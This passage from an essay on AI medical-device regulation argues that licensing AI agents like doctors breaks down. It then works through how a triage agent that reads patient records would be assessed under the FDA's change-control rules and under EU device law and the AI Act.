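The comment period for the paper closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

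### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Several recent papers propose licensing medical AI much as authorities license doctors, and the FDA cites some of them. The comparison is useful because nobody can test every case, and licensing doesn't require it. But licensing a person relies on facts about people that aren't true of software.

A doctor can treat only so many patients. If supervisors check a new doctor's first 1,000 decisions and find no serious mistakes, her failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, she would make about 15 serious mistakes in a year of 5,000 decisions. An agent with the same record could start work in 200 clinics the next day. If each clinic handles 5,000 readings a week, the agent could make 3,000 serious mistakes in its first week.

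Copies of the agent would also make similar mistakes, as three Waymo cars did when they entered the same closure, so a second copy couldn't give a patient an independent second opinion.

Doctors learn new treatments and forget old ones, and regulators don't re-examine them after each change. But doctors change slowly, so one who was competent on Friday will almost certainly be competent on Monday, whereas an agent may have a different language model by then. A licence for an agent would therefore have to apply to a specific version, or to a version plus a defined range of changes, so the regulator would again need a change control plan.

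Examination results may also be weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a student. Language models can do well on hard questions and still fail easy ones, whereas examiners can reasonably assume that a student who can diagnose a difficult case can also read a thermometer. A published test may also have been in the model's training data, a problem that the FDA's paper acknowledges.

An agent is easier to license in other ways. It can retake a large examination after every update. A regulator could also limit the number of clinics using the agent at first and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, so that supervised practice grows in proportion to use.

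Some governments are experimenting with staged use. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. Utah's 2026 pilot of autonomous prescription renewal goes further by giving software a task that licensed professionals normally do. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

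### Taking the clinic's agent through both systems

Suppose a company wants to sell the clinic's agent in the US and the EU. The agent reads patients' records and decides whom a nurse should call. The company wants the agent to learn from use, and the agent's language model comes from an outside supplier.

In the US, the company might have to use the route for new types of device, because the FDA has authorised nothing similar. The agency could then set special requirements, such as a plan for monitoring performance. The FDA hasn't settled what evidence it would expect, but the company should prepare at least the following:

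- tests showing that the tools retrieve the right patient's record and that any fixed limits work
- a comparison with clinicians' decisions on new cases, with repeated runs, reworded notes and separate results for important groups of patients
- a silent trial in several clinics, followed by a study of how nurses use the agent's advice
- a monitoring plan that includes a random sample of filed readings

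In the EU, the company would need clinical evidence and an outside assessment under device law. The AI Act would also require it to document how it manages risks, keeps logs, and lets people oversee and overrule the agent. Because the agent learns, Article 15 would require the company to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. The clinic's agent could create such a loop by learning from readings it had wrongly filed.

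The two systems would probably treat the company's planned changes in similar ways, although neither has published a decision on an agent like this.

| Change | US change control plan | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically record the low pressure that a patient's cardiologist accepts, within fixed limits | Possible, if the company tests the limits and how accurately the agent reads the notes | Possible under the AI Act if documented in advance, but device law may require a new assessment |
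| Revise the instructions each month after human review | Possible, if the plan defines the purpose, tests and pass marks | Same as above |
| Let the agent write general lessons and use them overnight | Unlikely, because the company can't describe the changes in advance | Unlikely to qualify as a planned change |
| Switch to the supplier's new language model | Probably needs a new submission, unless the plan covers that specific kind of replacement | Probably needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |

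The company's most realistic choice is to freeze the language model and turn off general learning. The agent could still record patients' accepted pressures in the US, and in the EU if the outside assessors agreed. The company could collect nurses' corrections in a separate file, turn the useful ones into a monthly revision, and test that revision before any clinic received it. It would also need a contract that stops the supplier from changing or withdrawing the model without notice, because neither regulator's approval of the agent would bind the supplier.
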